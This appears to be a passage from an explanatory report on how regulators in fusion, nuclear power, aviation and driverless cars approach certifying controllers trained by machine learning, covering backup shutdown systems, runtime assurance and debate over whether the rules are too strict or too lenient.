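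A learned controller for normal operation would fall between these extremes. The shutdown system protects the plant against the controller's mistakes, but each serious mistake is a demand on that system. With one demand a year and one shutdown failure in 10,000 demands, the plant would be unprotected once in 10,000 years on average. A learned controller that causes ten demands a year would raise that rate to once in 1,000 years, even though it isn't classified as a safety system. Regulators therefore have reason to ask how often the controller would trigger a shutdown, which engineers can measure in a few years of operation.

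### How fusion machines are licensed

Fusion has no chain reaction, and the reaction stops when a controller loses a tokamak's plasma. The main dangers to the public are radioactive materials, chiefly tritium (a form of hydrogen used as fuel) and dust from the vessel walls. In 2023, the NRC decided to regulate fusion machines under the framework it uses for radioactive materials and particle accelerators, rather than as reactors, and Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024. Massachusetts licenses such materials itself, so the state regulates SPARC. The UK also exempted fusion plants from nuclear site licences in 2023, but France licenses ITER as a nuclear installation.

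These arrangements affect how much evidence a learned plasma controller needs. If the operator can show that the building would contain the tritium even after the worst disruption, public safety doesn't depend on the controller, and the operator could probably use a learned one without asking the regulator to approve the network itself. ITER follows this logic by separating plasma control from both the interlocks that protect the machine and the nuclear safety system.

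The owners and their insurers still bear most of the risk of wrecking the machine. They may want stronger evidence than the regulator does, because a disruption that releases no tritium could put an expensive machine out of service for months.

### Approvals so far

No civil aviation or nuclear authority is publicly known to have approved a controller trained by reinforcement learning for a safety function. The closest example in aviation is probably the collision avoidance system ACAS X, which the FAA counts as an existing use of machine learning. Its designers used dynamic programming on a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters to compute the best advice for each situation. Engineers can look up any entry in the resulting table, and the system normally advises a pilot rather than flying the aircraft.

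The next learned system to be certified may have been one that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said such a system might be certified early in 2026. It would locate traffic rather than control the aircraft, so its approval would not be a precedent for learned control.

Learned software already performs a safety function on the roads. Waymo's taxis use neural networks to perceive and predict traffic, and they carry passengers without a human driver under state permits. California's permits authorize an operator and a service without certifying that a particular network is safe, and no federal authority approved the software in advance.

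### Four differences

| | Aircraft | Road vehicles | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation evidence | Data and scenarios must represent operating conditions | Credibility criteria for virtual tools, plus track and road tests (UN) | Long-standing validation of accident codes, nothing specific to training |
| Changes to the policy | Assurance for every version, no learning in operation | Review of updates that affect an approval (UN), no advance federal approval (US) | Operator assesses each change and seeks approval for significant ones |
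| Independent backup | No single failure may be catastrophic | Vehicle has to handle its own failures, for example by stopping | Separate shutdown system |
| After approval | Performance indicators and incident reports | Monitoring, data recording and reports (UN), crash reports (US) | Periodic tests and event reports |

The most important difference is that a nuclear plant has a shutdown system to back up the learned controller. An error in the training simulator can make the controller fail without affecting the shutdown system, provided that system works in the conditions the controller creates. A driverless car has no comparable backup, because stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing can itself be dangerous. The car's safety therefore depends much more on the learned software, and the argument that the software is safe depends more on simulation.

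Aviation authorities have not yet decided how to treat runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup. The FAA lists it as a research topic and asks why engineers would use the trusted system only as a backup if it can guarantee safe performance. The usual answer is that the backup can keep the aircraft safe but can't complete the flight efficiently. The FAA also asks how confident engineers can be in the backup's guarantee, which is the harder question. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on a three-year project that examined runtime assurance among other methods. Its abstract concludes that assurance and certification still need significant advances.

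### Whether the rules are too strict or too lenient

Developers can argue that aviation's rules block useful systems because of how those systems were built rather than how they perform. A small policy with a complete closed-loop proof would still fail a traceability audit, and the draft industry standard does not cover it if its designers used reinforcement learning. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market. EASA (2026) notes that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not achieve, so delaying them can lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

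The delay may also be long. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035. Limits on critical uses also make it hard to gather experience with them. The FAA's approach is to start with less critical functions, but years of trimming a drone's flight path would not show that a policy can land an airliner in a crosswind.

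Other critics object that authorities accept too much. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft safety and warns against giving AI even limited authority in critical situations. Halldale reports that the association does not believe the label "AI" justifies accepting less control or understanding.

The concern about weak evidence applies most clearly to road vehicles. Manufacturers write their own safety cases, and a credibility assessment can be thorough without supporting any claim about rare crashes. It is also hard to test whether a system meets the standard of a competent human driver. An agenda for meetings after the UN rules were adopted, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, still lists how to assess that standard, along with safety performance indicators and *end-to-end systems*, in which one network turns camera images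 into driving commands. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

Monitoring after approval partly makes up for this weakness. A large fleet reveals frequent, minor failures within weeks, but the first report of a rare failure that kills many people may be the accident itself. A taxi company can also start in one city and expand as its record improves, while the operator of a single power plant has no such option.

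The complaint that regulators are too strict is most convincing for functions whose failure has minor consequences or that have an independent backup. For these functions, a frozen policy, a measured rate of interventions and a tested backup give an authority most of what it needs, however the policy was trained. Without such a backup, an authority that stopped requiring traceability would have to rely mainly on the simulator, and a credibility assessment based on a few dozen real tests cannot show that a controller meets a target of one failure in a billion hours.
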